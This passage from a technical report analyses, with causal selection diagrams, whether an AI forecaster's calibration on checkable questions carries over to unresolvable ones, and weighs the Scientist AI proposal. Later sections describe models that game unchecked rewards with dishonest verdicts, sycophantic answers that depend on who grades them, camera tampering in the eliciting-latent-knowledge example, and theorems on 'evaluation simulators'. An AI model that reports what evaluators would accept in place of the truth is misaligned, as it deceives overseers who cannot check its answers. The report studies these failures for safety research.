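True and false statements with the same forecast must therefore be equally likely to enter the record. If the graph doesn't imply this independence, no method can recover the curve from the record without further assumptions, however many questions resolve.

Data from outside the record can help. Suppose the user also knows some further variables C for all questions, resolvable or not, and Y is independent of R given F and C. Then

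P(Y=1 | F=p) = Σ_c P(Y=1 | F=p, C=c, R=1) P(C=c | F=p)

This has the same form as the earlier transport formula, with C in place of K. It gives the curve for resolvable and unresolvable questions together. For the unresolvable ones alone, the weights are P(C=c | F=p, R=0).

### What affects whether anyone records the answer

Questions like these are a familiar problem in statistics, where surveys and medical records often have gaps. Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, draw causal graphs in which the reasons for the gaps appear as variables. In their example, a school knows every student's age and gender but not everyone's weight, and the question is how common obesity is:

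- If some students accidentally lose their questionnaires, the data are missing completely at random.
- If teenagers rebel and refuse to answer, the data are missing at random. This confusing term means that the gaps depend only on variables that the researchers know for everyone, in this case age.
- If obese students are too embarrassed to answer, the data are missing not at random.

Most statistical software assumes one of the first two situations. Mohan and Pearl complain that this has encouraged a habit of assuming data are missing at random without checking whether that is reasonable.

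For forecasts, the answer Y is missing for some questions, while K and F are known for all of them. An arrow K → R makes the answers missing at random. For example, inquiries may settle questions about transport ministries more often than questions about intelligence services. The user can correct for this by reweighting, as when S points at K.

Evidence can also affect what people record. Journalists are more likely to investigate a minister who already looks guilty, so the diagram has an arrow E → R. Castro and colleagues give a medical example in which patients have a biopsy only if a mole looks suspicious, so biopsy results don't represent moles in general. But given everything that made the mole look suspicious, knowing whether the patient had a biopsy gives no further information about cancer. Conditioning on the forecast alone may not be enough to remove the selection effect. If a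 model uses only a mole's diameter, then among moles of the same size, those that doctors chose to biopsy will look worse in other ways, and more of them will be cancerous. A record based on biopsies would then overstate the risk for a mole of that size. The user can correct for this by adding to C the features that worried the doctors.

The arrows E → R and S → E have very different consequences. If the evidence led people to look for the answer, the relation between evidence and truth is the same in both groups of questions, and the curve is recoverable by adjusting for the evidence. If the evidence itself arises differently, the relation changes, and adjusting for the evidence doesn't help. Secrecy can produce the harmful version within a single population. An agency that keeps no files leaves only testimony as evidence, and its lack of files also prevents anyone from settling the question:

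R ← secrecy → E ← Y

Holding E or F fixed opens this path. Resolution could even affect the evidence, for instance if officials keep better files because they expect an audit. Mohan and Pearl normally assume that whether a value is missing affects none of the other variables, so a selection diagram with S at E suits this case better.

### When the answer itself affects the record

The hardest case for a track record is an arrow from Y to R. Many works rule it out at the start, including *Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery from Complete Data to Missing Data* (2026), which calls it self-masking and lists its absence among the usual assumptions. That assumption isn't safe for forecasting records. Paleka and colleagues examined a benchmark of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, some of which had much later deadlines, such as whether Sudan would have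 a civil war before 2036. Such a question can resolve early only if the event happens. At least 3.8% of the questions in that benchmark had resolved early in this way, and in another benchmark at least 10% were trivial to answer for anyone who knew when they had resolved.

Questions that researchers generate from news articles have a similar problem, because newspapers rarely mention dull events that didn't happen. Paleka and colleagues also describe a company that shuts down in early 2025. In 2024, someone could reasonably have asked a forecaster about its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and the right answer would have been zero. But newspapers write less about a company after it closes, so this question is unlikely to appear in a set generated from later news.

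To see what this does to calibration, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, half of them with true statements. It gives 80% to 500 statements, of which 400 are true, and 20% to the other 500, of which 100 are true. It is perfectly calibrated on the whole set. But people record the answer for 60% of the true statements and only 20% of the false ones:

| Forecast | Recorded | Of which true | Unrecorded | Of which true |
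|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 260 | 240 (92%) | 240 | 160 (67%) |
| 20% | 140 | 60 (43%) | 360 | 40 (11%) |

According to the record, the model's 80% forecasts are too low and its 20% forecasts are much too low. On the unrecorded questions, both are too high. A user who relied on the record to correct the model would raise its forecasts, making them less accurate on the unrecorded questions, where nobody can check them.

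Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this can't be determined from the record alone by constructing two models that produce the same record. In one, half of all statements are true, and true statements are more likely to be recorded. In the other, the record is a random sample, and more than half of all statements are true. With the recording rates above, the first model gives a record in which 75% of the answers are true. The second gives the same record if 75% of all statements are true.

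If only the answer affects whether a question is recorded, the odds ratio between two forecasts is the same in the record as everywhere else. Among recorded questions, the odds of truth are 12 to 1 at a forecast of 80% and 3 to 4 at a forecast of 20%, a ratio of 16. Among unrecorded questions, the odds are 2 to 1 and 1 to 8, which is also a ratio of 16. The record is therefore a fair measure of how well the forecasts separate true statements from false ones, but it is misleading about how likely a statement with a given forecast is to be true.

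Mohan and Pearl show that researchers can sometimes recover the distribution of a variable when some of its values are missing. In their example, people's income affects whether they report it, but researchers know everyone's work experience. Among people who report their income, researchers can measure how common each level of experience is at each level of income. They can then combine this with the distribution of experience in the whole population to work out the distribution of income.

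Here the forecast takes the place of work experience. Among recorded questions, the model gave 80% to four fifths of the true statements and one fifth of the false ones. It gave 80% to 240 of the 600 unrecorded statements, or 40%. At those rates, a third of the 600 must be true, which gives the correct figures: 67% of the statements given 80% are true, and 11% of the rest. This is the label-shift correction again, and it requires two conditions. First, the forecasts must be informative. If the model gave 80% equally often to true and false statements, the share given 80% would not depend on how many were true. Second, among statements with the same true answer, the forecast must be independent of whether the answer was recorded. This condition fails if striking evidence both raises the forecast and attracts investigators.

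Survey researchers also track down a random sample of the people who didn't respond, a remedy that Mohan and Pearl mention briefly. A user could likewise settle a random sample of the questions that remain open only because nobody has spent the money to settle them, but this wouldn't help with questions that no investigation could settle.

### No outcomes and no counterparts

Trivial transport is impossible for unresolvable questions because it needs outcomes from the target. Most practical recalibration methods need them too. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) rescales language models' forecasts separately for each of three domains of biological data, fitting two parameters to past outcomes from that domain. Even after rescaling, the models' Brier scores ranged from 0.203 to 0.245 in the hardest domain, compared with 0.165 to 0.209 in another.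 The paper notes that the method cannot be used for a new kind of experiment without past outcomes, and that it may be invalid when the data shift.

The user therefore depends entirely on source questions that resemble those in the target, and there may not be any. Designers of forecasting questions try hard to remove whatever makes a question difficult to resolve. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) has an AI agent check that each question defines its key terms, gives an unambiguous date and states exact numerical thresholds. The agent also looks for technicalities that could make a question resolve against its spirit. The instructions in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) for generating questions from news articles require a verifiable yes-or-no outcome within a stated period. These rules are sensible for a benchmark,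 but they keep questions with vague terms, no date or no observable outcome out of the source.

This is a failure of overlap, which a larger sample can't fix. Mohan and Pearl explain that researchers need some recorded cases for every combination of variables, because otherwise the unrecorded cases could take any values. Castro and colleagues make the same point about scanners and patients, where there is no guarantee of how a model will perform on kinds of variation absent from its training data.

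The obvious way to remove an S arrow at E can also violate overlap. In the example of the agency without files, the user could add "keeps no files" to K. The difference in evidence would then come from a measured feature, S would point at K instead of E, and reweighting would be the right method. But if nobody ever settles questions about agencies without files, the source contains no questions with this feature, and P(Y=1 | F=p, K=k) is undefined there. Leaving the feature out of K brings back the S arrow at E, so the formula cannot be used either way.

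How serious this is depends on why a question is unresolvable. If a fire destroyed one politician's diary and spared another's, the two diaries are probably alike in other respects, so the surviving one is a good counterpart for the lost one. If the owner burned the diary, surviving diaries are a poor guide, because its contents may have been the reason for burning it. A question about what would have happened if a failed bank had survived has no resolvable counterpart, although questions about the effects of policies that researchers have tested in experiments may come close.

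Suppose a guardrail of the kind that Bengio and colleagues propose blocks every action to which it assigns more than a 10% chance of harm. The forecast alone then determines whether an outcome appears, so the diagram has an arrow F → R, and Y is independent of R given F. By d-separation, the curve should be recoverable, but only up to 10%, because the record contains no outcomes for higher forecasts. To estimate the rest of the curve, someone would have to let some of the blocked actions go ahead.

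### Whether Y is the same variable

All of these diagrams assume that Y means the same thing in both populations. In medical imaging, this assumption fails when two hospitals grade the same image on different scales. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution unless researchers make explicit assumptions about how the grading differs, and suggest that someone may have to relabel part of the data. For unresolvable questions, nobody can supply new labels.

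A track record often contains a substitute for the truth. In the minister example, the user wants to know whether she knew about the fraud, but the record might contain a court's verdict instead. A court can only convict on the evidence before it, so the graph is Y → evidence in court → verdict. Suppose that, among 100 ministers whose cases look the same to the model, 80 knew, but the court found sufficient proof against only 60 and convicted none of the innocent. A model that gives 60% in these cases is calibrated for verdicts but 20 points too low for whether the ministers knew. Castro and colleagues describe the same effect in models trained on hand-drawn tumor outlines. These models learn to imitate the people who drew the outlines rather than to find the tumor's true boundary.

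Given a complete causal model, the theory also gives counterfactual questions a definite answer, though nobody can observe it. *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2016) defines a counterfactual as the solution of the model's equations after replacing one of them and keeping the background conditions as they were. To find out whether there would have been a recession without a bank failure, one would replace the equation for the failure with "the bank survives" and solve for the rest. But the question as people usually ask it may not specify a single replacement, so it may not have a single true answer. The bank could have survived because the government rescued it the night before, or because it never made the bad loans, and the economy might have fared differently in each case.

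Some statements have no settled truth conditions even when everyone agrees on the facts. Two people may know exactly what a school reform cost and how pupils' test scores changed, and still disagree about whether it "failed". P*(Y=1 | F=p) is then undefined. An S arrow at Y would misrepresent the problem, because it means that Y exists in the target but arises differently there. The user could replace the statement with a precise one, such as "test scores fell within five years of the reform", but would then need a new forecast, because the model's 80% was for the original statement.

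## Which invariance assumptions must hold of the world model itself?

None of the diagrams for resolvable and unresolvable questions had an S arrow into the forecast F. Such an arrow would mean that the equation for F can differ between the two kinds of question, which seems impossible because a trained network is a fixed function. Its weights are the same whether the question concerns next month's election or a dead politician's motives, and the same input always produces the same probability. Bengio and colleagues also define their predictor as stateless, so its output depends only on the current query.

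The argument is right about the equation, but it doesn't settle whether calibration carries over. The curve P(Y=1 | F=p) depends on everything that goes into the forecast. If the network responds to anything besides the evidence that differs between the populations, the same function can be well calibrated on resolvable questions and badly calibrated on unresolvable ones.

### Forecasts that respond to checkability

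Let C stand for cues that a question is checkable. A deadline, a numerical threshold or a named data source suggests that someone will look up the answer. A question about what somebody "really" wanted suggests that nobody can. If the forecast depends on such cues, then even among questions with the same features K, the diagram contains the path

S → C → F ← E ← Y

S points at C because the two populations of questions look different. F is a collider, so the path stays closed until we condition on the forecast, as a calibration curve does. A forecast of 90% could then come from strong evidence or from the cue, and knowing which population the question belongs to helps tell which. Leaving C out of the graph doesn't avoid the problem, because S then has to point at F, just as it had to point at recovery when age was missing from the clinic graph.

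Suppose the evidence on each question is either strong or weak. With strong evidence, 90% of statements are true, and with weak evidence, 30% are. Each kind makes up half the questions in both populations. On checkable questions, the model reports exactly these rates. On uncheckable ones, it also gives 90% to half of the weak cases, regardless of whether the statements are true. For 1,000 questions of each sort:

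| | Checkable | Uncheckable |
|---|---|---|
| Statements forecast at 90% | 500 | 750 |
| Of which true | 450 (90%) | 525 (70%) |
| Statements forecast at 30% | 500 | 250 |
| Of which true | 150 (30%) | 75 (30%) |

Of the 750 statements in the right-hand column, 500 have strong evidence, and 450 of those are true. The other 250 have weak evidence, and 75 of those are true. So the model's 90% forecasts are right only 70% of the time, although nothing in the world differs. The evidence is equally good in both populations, it bears on the truth in the same way, and 600 of the 1,000 statements are true in each.

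A user can see by counting that 90% forecasts have become more common, but applying the label-shift correction makes the forecasts less accurate. In the track record, 75% of true statements and 12.5% of false ones received 90%. The model gives 90% to three quarters of the uncheckable statements, which at those rates would happen only if every uncheckable statement were true. The correction would therefore raise both the 90% and the 30% forecasts to 100%, when the right figures are 70% and 30%.

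Holding C fixed closes the path. Among questions that look equally checkable, a given forecast corresponds to the same probability of Y=1 in both populations, so F and C together are S-admissible. But the formula then requires P(Y=1 | F=p, C=uncheckable) from the source, and a track record contains few or no questions that looked uncheckable when the model answered them, apart from cases like an archive that opens unexpectedly. As with the agency that keeps no files, measuring the problematic variable removes the S arrow but leaves little or no overlap between the populations.

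Ignoring the cue isn't always right, however, because calibration can carry over without invariance if the forecaster already has the right probabilities for both populations. In an earlier example, statements about private decisions were true 60% of the time if the decisions became public and 40% of the time if they stayed secret. A forecaster using these rates would give 60% to the checkable statements and 40% to the uncheckable ones, and would be calibrated on both. Its forecasts depend on C, so d-separation doesn't guarantee that calibration carries over, but they differ by exactly as much as the true rates do. The argument for Scientist AI relies on the forecaster having the right probabilities in this way, rather than on invariance.

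A model can also respond to the cue by giving less informative probabilities. If it gave 60% to every uncheckable statement in the table, it would be perfectly calibrated on them but useless for telling true statements from false ones.

### Why training could produce such a forecaster

Training adjusts forecasts using a score, which nobody can compute if the answer is never recorded. If a statement with weak evidence has a 30% chance of being true, a forecast of 30% receives an average Brier penalty of 0.21, and a forecast of 90% receives 0.57. This difference of 0.36 keeps the model's forecasts at 30% on checkable questions, but it is absent on uncheckable ones.

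A small reward from another source can then determine which probability the model reports. Suppose human raters also add a bonus of 0.05 for a confident answer, unless they notice that the evidence is weak, which they do half the time. Moving from 30% to 90% on a checkable question gains at most 0.05 and loses 0.36, but on an uncheckable question it gains 0.05 whenever the raters miss the weakness and loses nothing. A model that maximizes its total reward could therefore behave exactly as in the table.

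*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows that rewards of this kind can change a model's answers. In one experiment, small language models judge whether computer programs are correct. An input on which a program fails confirms that the program is buggy, but no test can confirm that a program is correct. The model receives a reward of b for every verdict of "correct", which is not checked, and a reward of r for a verdict of "buggy" with an input that exposes the bug. If the model finds such an input in a fraction p of its attempts, an honest attempt on a buggy program earns pr on average, while calling the program correct always earns b. For a model with p = 0.735, honesty gives the higher average reward only if r is more than 1.36 times b.

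This comparison predicted the results well. Across seven conditions, including logic problems and school mathematics, no run with pr above b ended in collapse, which the researchers define as honest verdicts in at most 20% of the relevant cases. In six of the conditions, they found lower rewards at which every run collapsed. Too large a reward for the checkable verdict caused the opposite error. When pr was three times b, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. On one set of logic problems, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal state before this training could still identify the right answer after the model's verdicts had collapsed, so the training had changed what the model reported without removing the information.

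These models gave verdicts rather than probabilities, and their training deliberately rewarded verdicts that had not been checked. A forecaster scored only against recorded answers has no such incentive. The result applies more directly to systems whose training also includes human approval, since raters often approve answers they can't check.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, give a reason to expect that a model will not learn an exception for uncheckable questions if its training never rewards one. Networks tend to fit simple functions before complicated ones, and a single rule for all questions is simpler than a rule with an exception. But they add that some errors in human feedback are also systematic and simple. For example, a model can reduce its training loss by learning to agree with the user.

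Their own method makes the cue explicit. During training, each prompt describes how good the evaluator is, and in deployment the user describes a better evaluator than any in the training data. In one experiment, a model had to decide whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right, and the reward favored agreement to the degree given in the description. When the description specified an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions. The model trained with descriptions accepted more wrong answers as the description became more permissive.

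In the selection diagram, the user sets C by intervention, which cuts the arrow from S to C. But the chosen value lies outside the training data, so overlap fails and the method relies on extrapolation. In three of nine runs, the model didn't learn to use the description and remained sycophantic. The experiment also shows that a model can easily learn to give different answers to the same sum depending on who will grade them, although here the researchers trained it to do so.

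### Eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a more general version of this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. In a standard example from LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, developers train a model to predict what security cameras will show, then search for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of these actions would tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks fine whatever happens. The model's internal state may contain information about the tampering, because the model needs it to predict the footage. The problem is to train the model to report that information.

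Harris and colleagues recount that the original work contrasts two reporters that training might produce. A direct translator reports what the model internally represents, while a human simulator reports what a human judge would conclude from the limited evidence. The two give the same answers wherever the judge is right.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this contrast into theorems. They use causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with additional nodes for an agent's decisions and for the utility, or reward, that its training maximizes. In their example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from a report that contains temperature, rainfall and wind speed but not sunshine. Leaving out the question itself, the diagram is:

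```
sunshine → measurements → answer → reward
measurements → reward
```

The developers can reward correct answers about rainfall because they have the measurement. They have no record of sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. In this report's notation, Y has no arrow to the training signal when the question is unresolvable.

Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthful answers, which are correct, from honest answers, which give the value most probable under the agent's own model of the world. If a football referee trusts a linesman who is nearly always right, some of the referee's honest calls will still be wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that truthfulness and honesty coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the answer. Developers might therefore hope that rewarding correct answers wherever they can check them will make the agent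 honest everywhere.

### The impossibility theorems

To see whether this works, Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator to the diagram, who might be a person or an automated process. The evaluator forms a best guess about the answer, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if its own answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. An evaluation simulator is an agent that always gives the answer the evaluator would give. Two theorems describe when training can produce one:

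- **Theorem 5.1.** If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that is optimal in training is an evaluation simulator.
- **Theorem 5.2.** If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, and the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are optimal in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

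A mistake is learnable if the agent's observations make the evaluator's wrong verdict more likely than the right one, as when an engineer always overlooks the same kind of bug. Random slips aren't learnable, because an agent that can't predict them still does best by giving the true answer. They do, however, distort the answers of a system that reports probabilities. If an evaluator reverses one verdict in ten at random, a forecaster scored against those verdicts does best by reporting 90% for statements that are certainly true.

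The proof of Theorem 5.2 is short:

1. Consider two possible goals: giving the most probable true answer, and matching the evaluator's verdict.
2. During training the evaluator is always right, so the same answers are optimal for both goals.
3. An agent that pursues the second goal everywhere is therefore optimal in training.
4. Outside training, the evaluator is sometimes wrong, and there this agent gives the evaluator's answer instead of the truth.
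5. If the training strategy is indifferent between optimal agents, it may produce this one.

Suppose developers train a model to judge code, using only snippets that a human engineer has labeled correctly. A model that learned to predict correctness and a model that learned to predict the engineer's label would both have a perfect record on these snippets. If the developers then ask about code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find, the first model will reject it and the second will accept it.

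This resembles the earlier proof that an effect isn't transportable, which used two models with identical source data and different answers in the target. Unlike in that proof, users can see the forecasts in the target, including whether the model accepts the flawed code. But they can't tell which of the two models they have without knowing whether the code is flawed.

An evaluation simulator's forecast also depends on checkability. What an evaluator can find out differs between the populations and affects the forecast, so it plays the same role as C. For a ministry whose archives have opened, the evaluator's conclusion about what the minister knew is correct. For a ministry with closed archives, the evaluator has only press coverage, and the simulator outputs what someone would conclude from that coverage, even if the model's internal state contains better information.

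Theorem 5.2 depends mainly on the condition of indifference. The paper calls a training strategy indifferent between two agents if it may produce either one "for all the developers know". The theorem therefore establishes that a dishonest agent with a perfect record exists, and that developers who can't exclude it have no guarantee that the agent they train is honest. It doesn't establish how likely training is to produce a dishonest one. The paper's abstract omits the condition and rules out every feedback-based strategy that depends only on behavior, which is a stronger claim than the theorem. Real training methods do favor some functions over others, including simple ones, but nobody has shown that reporting the truth is simpler for a network than reporting what people would accept.

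The theorems cover single best guesses, not probabilities, but the reasoning behind Theorem 5.2 applies to probabilities too. If the verdict always matches the truth in training, a forecaster that reports the probability of a favorable verdict earns the same Brier score in training as one that reports the probability that the claim is true. The theorems also assume that the agent and developers describe the world with the same variables, so they don't address the difficulty of translating between different concepts.

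### How Scientist AI is meant to avoid the problem

Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues propose a training method that changes both the data and the objective and is meant to favor the honest predictor.

The change to the data, called contextualization, is to record most text only as something that somebody wrote, with the source and date. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give the example that "the Sun revolves around the Earth" is false, but that Ptolemy wrote it is true. If someone flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat them, but the predictor should only learn more about the people who make them. Direct measurements, the output of executed code and proven theorems enter the data in a separate factual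 syntax. LawZero's example is the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024.

Users then ask their questions in the factual syntax. Asking whether the minister knew about the fraud calls for a probability that she did, while asking whether people would say she knew calls for a prediction about people. In effect, the design gives the direct translator and the human simulator separate questions.

That would achieve little if the predictor never received a training signal about claims whose truth nobody records. It receives this signal indirectly. Whenever the data contain a record that somebody asserted X, a component called the Explainer has to include "X is true" among the possible explanations, perhaps alongside "the author wanted to damage a rival". The predictor assigns probabilities to these explanations, and training adjusts the probabilities according to how well the explanations account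 for the records. The truth of an unresolvable statement therefore affects the training objective only through the traces it leaves in the data.

An explanation might fit the records even if its statements don't mean what their words say. For example, "X is true" could come to mean "most people accept X". Bengio and colleagues argue that compression counts against such explanations. The same words appear in measurements, translations, paraphrases, contradictions and the statements of many people, and a single factual meaning accounts for all of them, while a special meaning for some cases makes the theory longer. Under a prior that halves a theory's weight for every additional bit, a 20-bit exception reduces the weight by a factor of about a million, which the theory has to offset by fitting the data better.

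The compression argument is stronger against exceptions than against a wrong meaning that applies everywhere. A theory in which "true" always means "accepted by most people" needs no exceptions. It fails only on records where measurements contradict popular belief, so the data must contain enough of these records, and they are scarce for unresolvable questions. If the evidence about a minister consists entirely of testimony, "she knew" and "her colleagues believed that she knew" predict almost the same records. The argument then has to rely on what these words mean in cases where the truth was later established.

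The objective also differs from the one in Friedl and colleagues' theorems. Bengio and colleagues require that it reach its minimum only if the predictor equals the Bayesian posterior on every query, including those about unobservable facts. The posterior is the probability that follows from a prior and the data, so it is well defined even when nobody knows the answer. An evaluation simulator deviates from the posterior on some queries, so unlike an honest predictor, it could not reach the minimum. No part of the training may reward a prediction for its consequences, which rules out bonuses from raters like the one in the earlier example. The predictor also would not start from a pretrained language model, so it would not inherit a tendency to imitate people.

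These are requirements for a system that does not yet exist. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but give no finished algorithm, and computing the posterior exactly is infeasible. Whether their proposal escapes Theorem 5.2 therefore depends on whether an objective that developers can compute still penalizes the simulator on questions that nobody can check.

### The premises as missing arrows

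Four premises of the accuracy argument concern the step from checkable to uncheckable questions, and each requires at least one arrow to be absent from the selection diagram.

**Mechanism sharing** (Requirement 3.32) requires every future variable to have exactly the same causal mechanism as some past variable. If the past is the source and the future is the target, this removes the S arrows into Y and E. Bengio and colleagues impose it on the model to express the assumption that causal laws don't change over time.

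Carrying calibration over to unresolvable questions requires mechanisms to match between questions with recorded answers and questions without them. Assuming that future variables share mechanisms with past ones doesn't quite guarantee this if past variables include every possible cause of a record, whether or not anyone observed it. A politician's secret intention in 2030 could satisfy that assumption by sharing its mechanism with a secret intention in 2010 that nobody ever discovered.

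In the ministers example, the 90% forecasts should have been 97.5% if the evidence arose as in the source, but 60% if it came from colleagues' accusations, and the user saw the same forecasts either way. A detailed world model could do better than a coarse diagram by treating a colleague's accusation and a log entry as different kinds of evidence, each with its own mechanism. It would then only need to assume that colleagues behave the same way whether or not the archives ever open.

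**Factual latent dominance (Assumption 4.10)** is the assumption that, with enough data, the most probable causal models will typically give unobserved facts a central role in explaining what people say. Bengio and colleagues argue for it informally, on the grounds that people's beliefs usually have causes in the world, that one fact can explain statements in many contexts, and that facts constrain each other, while different people can assert contradictory things. In the diagram, the assumption puts Y upstream of the testimony in E and removes a direct arrow from what an evaluator would accept to F. Where false beliefs spread for reasons unrelated to the facts, as with propaganda or rumor, popular belief may explain the records better than the truth does.

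**Adequate semantics (Assumption 4.11).** With enough data and computation, the predictor will not confidently exclude the intended reading of a statement unless the data rule it out. We can represent this in a selection diagram by adding a node for the predictor's reading of a statement, with no S arrow into it. The arguments for this assumption are again informal and appeal to the abilities of existing language models and to the way language builds new sentences from familiar parts. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the project, Bengio (2025) names this as the part most likely to prove hard. He has arguments that the meaning of unobserved variables should not drift, but says he can't completely rule out such drift. He suggests checking that the predictor interprets statements as an ordinary language model would, although such a model might itself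 have learned what people accept.

Assumption 4.13 (convergence on deployment queries) is that, as training continues, the share of deployment queries on which the predictor differs noticeably from the posterior falls to zero. The posterior doesn't depend on whether anyone will check the answer, except where that is evidence about the truth, so this assumption removes the harmful arrow from C to F. Bengio and colleagues offer no separate argument that training will achieve this convergence on queries without recorded answers, and the 90% example and Theorem 5.2 give reason to doubt that it will.

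The premise also concerns all deployment queries together. If the predictor is far from the posterior on 1% of them, and unresolvable questions make up 2%, it could be that far off on half of the unresolvable questions. The assumption rules this out in the limit of unlimited training, but not at any particular stage.

Bengio and colleagues say that the premises about factual latents and semantics are modeling and engineering premises, and that developers should test them where possible. This does not settle how much such tests can show without recorded answers.

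### Closeness to the posterior, not to the truth

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is weaker than the word "accuracy" suggests. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor accurate if it approaches the Bayesian posterior, covers the intended meaning of its queries and is epistemically cautious, meaning it rarely assigns more confidence than the posterior supports. At a tolerance of 10%, for example, a predictor isn't cautious on a query if it gives a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%. They acknowledge that the posterior can be mistaken if the data are insufficient, the prior is bad or the model class is wrong.

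More data can correct a bad prior on resolvable questions, but may never do so on unresolvable ones. The paper requires the data to reveal, in the limit, everything that observable variables can reveal about the causal structure of the world. Even then, two theories that agree on every observable variable but disagree about hidden intentions will keep the same relative odds, however much data is added.

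In the earlier example, either 60% or 40% of the statements about secret decisions were true, and no available data could distinguish the two cases. A predictor whose prior gives the cases equal weight will assign 50% to each statement. Its predictions are honest and match the posterior exactly, but they are miscalibrated by 10 percentage points in either case.

Bengio and colleagues replace such unresolvable questions with questions about posterior probability. For example, the prior and the data mathematically determine whether the posterior probability that the minister knew is below 30%, even though it remains uncertain whether she knew. With enough computation, the predictor can learn to answer questions of this kind correctly. They are resolvable in principle, but they are about what the data support.

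They also acknowledge that eliciting latent knowledge is "not fully resolved". Some of what the network represents internally might never appear in natural-language explanations. In his talk, Bengio says that the system may still leave out something it could have deduced, but that users can trust its confident answers given enough data and computation. This would be enough for a guardrail, which blocks an action when the answer is uncertain. However, the guarantee depends on the same premises about meaning and convergence, and if the predictor misinterprets a question, a confident answer would still mislead the user.

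### Each assumption and its missing arrow

The table lists the assumptions about the world and those about the model. Overlap must also hold, but it is not in the table because no arrow represents it. The arrow from C to F is harmful only when the forecast changes for reasons unrelated to the truth.

| Assumption | Missing arrow | Basis in the Scientist AI argument | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
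| True answers arise in the same way | S → Y | Required, between past and future | Officials keep archives closed because of what they contain |
| Evidence arises in the same way | S → E | Required, between past and future | Some cases leave files, others only testimony |
| The forecasting function is the same | S → F | Part of the predictor's definition | Developers use a different version or extra tools for some questions |
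| The forecast ignores whether anyone can check it | C → F | Assumed, through convergence on deployment queries | Raters reward confident answers that they can't verify |
| The forecast concerns the truth, not what people would accept | Evaluator's knowledge → F | Argued informally, through factual latent dominance | Popular belief explains the records as well as the truth does |
| The model reads statements in the same way | S → reading of the statement | Argued informally, through adequate semantics | "She knew" comes to mean "a court would find that she knew" |

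## Can these assumptions be tested if the target never yields an outcome?

A user can test some of them, because unresolvable questions lack only the true answer, Y. The types of question (K), the available evidence (E) and the forecasts (F) are all there to compare with those in the track record:

| Possible difference | Comparison that needs no target outcomes | What a mismatch shows |
|---|---|---|
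| Mix of questions (S → K) | Share of each type of question | How far the mix differs, which reweighting can correct |
| Forecasting function (S → F) | Forecasts for identical inputs | The developers use a different version or different tools |
| Response to cues (C → F) | Forecasts for one question, presented as checkable and as uncheckable | The cue affects the forecast |
| Evidence (S → E) or truth (S → Y) | Evidence on questions of the same type | Evidence or truth arises differently, but not which of them |

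The last row causes the trouble. On questions of type k, evidence e appears with probability

P*(e | k) = Σ_y P*(e | y, k) P*(y | k)

The user sees only the left-hand side. The right-hand side combines how often statements are true with how often true and false statements produce this evidence, and many combinations give the same total. In the example of the ministers, a change in the evidence could mean that the 90% forecasts were either too low or far too high.

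Both factors can also change without any visible effect. In that example's source, half the ministers knew about the fraud and half looked guilty. Suppose that in the target only a quarter knew, and the evidence points to guilt for 80% of them and for 40% of the rest. Then 500 of 1,000 ministers look guilty, 200 who knew and 300 who didn't. The model gives a probability of 90% to 500 statements, as in the source, but only 200 of them, or 40%, are true.

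### Independences that the diagram implies

Pearl and Bareinboim describe causal analysis as an engine that takes in assumptions, questions and data. Besides answers, it returns a list of the assumptions' testable implications, which are typically conditional independences. Suppose a user claims that resolvable and unresolvable questions about hidden facts differ only in their mix:

```
S → K → Y → E → F
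K → E
K → F
```

By d-separation, this diagram implies three independences that the user can test:

- **E ⊥ S | K.** Among questions of the same type, the evidence looks the same in both populations.
- **F ⊥ S | K, E.** Given the same type of question and the same evidence, so do the forecasts.
- **F ⊥ Y | K, E.** In the track record, the forecast says nothing about the answer beyond what the evidence says.

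If the third one fails, the model may have learned the answers from other sources, such as news articles in its training data. Its record would then make its judgment look better than it is. On unresolvable questions, it would have no learned answers to rely on.

The tests depend on how the user describes the evidence. If the description includes every word, no two files are alike, so they can't be compared. Recording only a few features, such as the number of independent witnesses and whether any documents survive, makes comparison possible, but the tests can't detect differences that the description omits.

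A test can refute the diagram but can't confirm it, because other diagrams are also consistent with a pass. One of them has S arrows into both Y and E, and can produce the invisible change described above.

### Incoherent forecasts

Logical inconsistencies between a model's forecasts can show that it is miscalibrated on unresolvable questions. Suppose a model makes forecasts about 1,000 ministers whose archives will never open, giving an average of 70% to "she knew" and, when asked separately, 45% to "she did not know". The true shares must add up to 100%, but the average forecasts add up to 115%. The gaps between average forecast and true share for the two statements must therefore total at least 15 percentage points, whatever the archives contain.

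*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) works out how much this reasoning can establish. The method treats the forecasts as prices and imagines a bettor who trades on a bundle of related statements and always assumes the worst possible outcome. If the bettor still expects a profit, that profit is a lower bound on the forecaster's calibration error. Kato tested four predictors on two public data sets without using the labels. All seven combinations that passed a pilot stage gave positive bounds, between 0.029 and 0.194. Each bound applies to a weighted average over a bundle, so it doesn't show which answer in the bundle is wrong.

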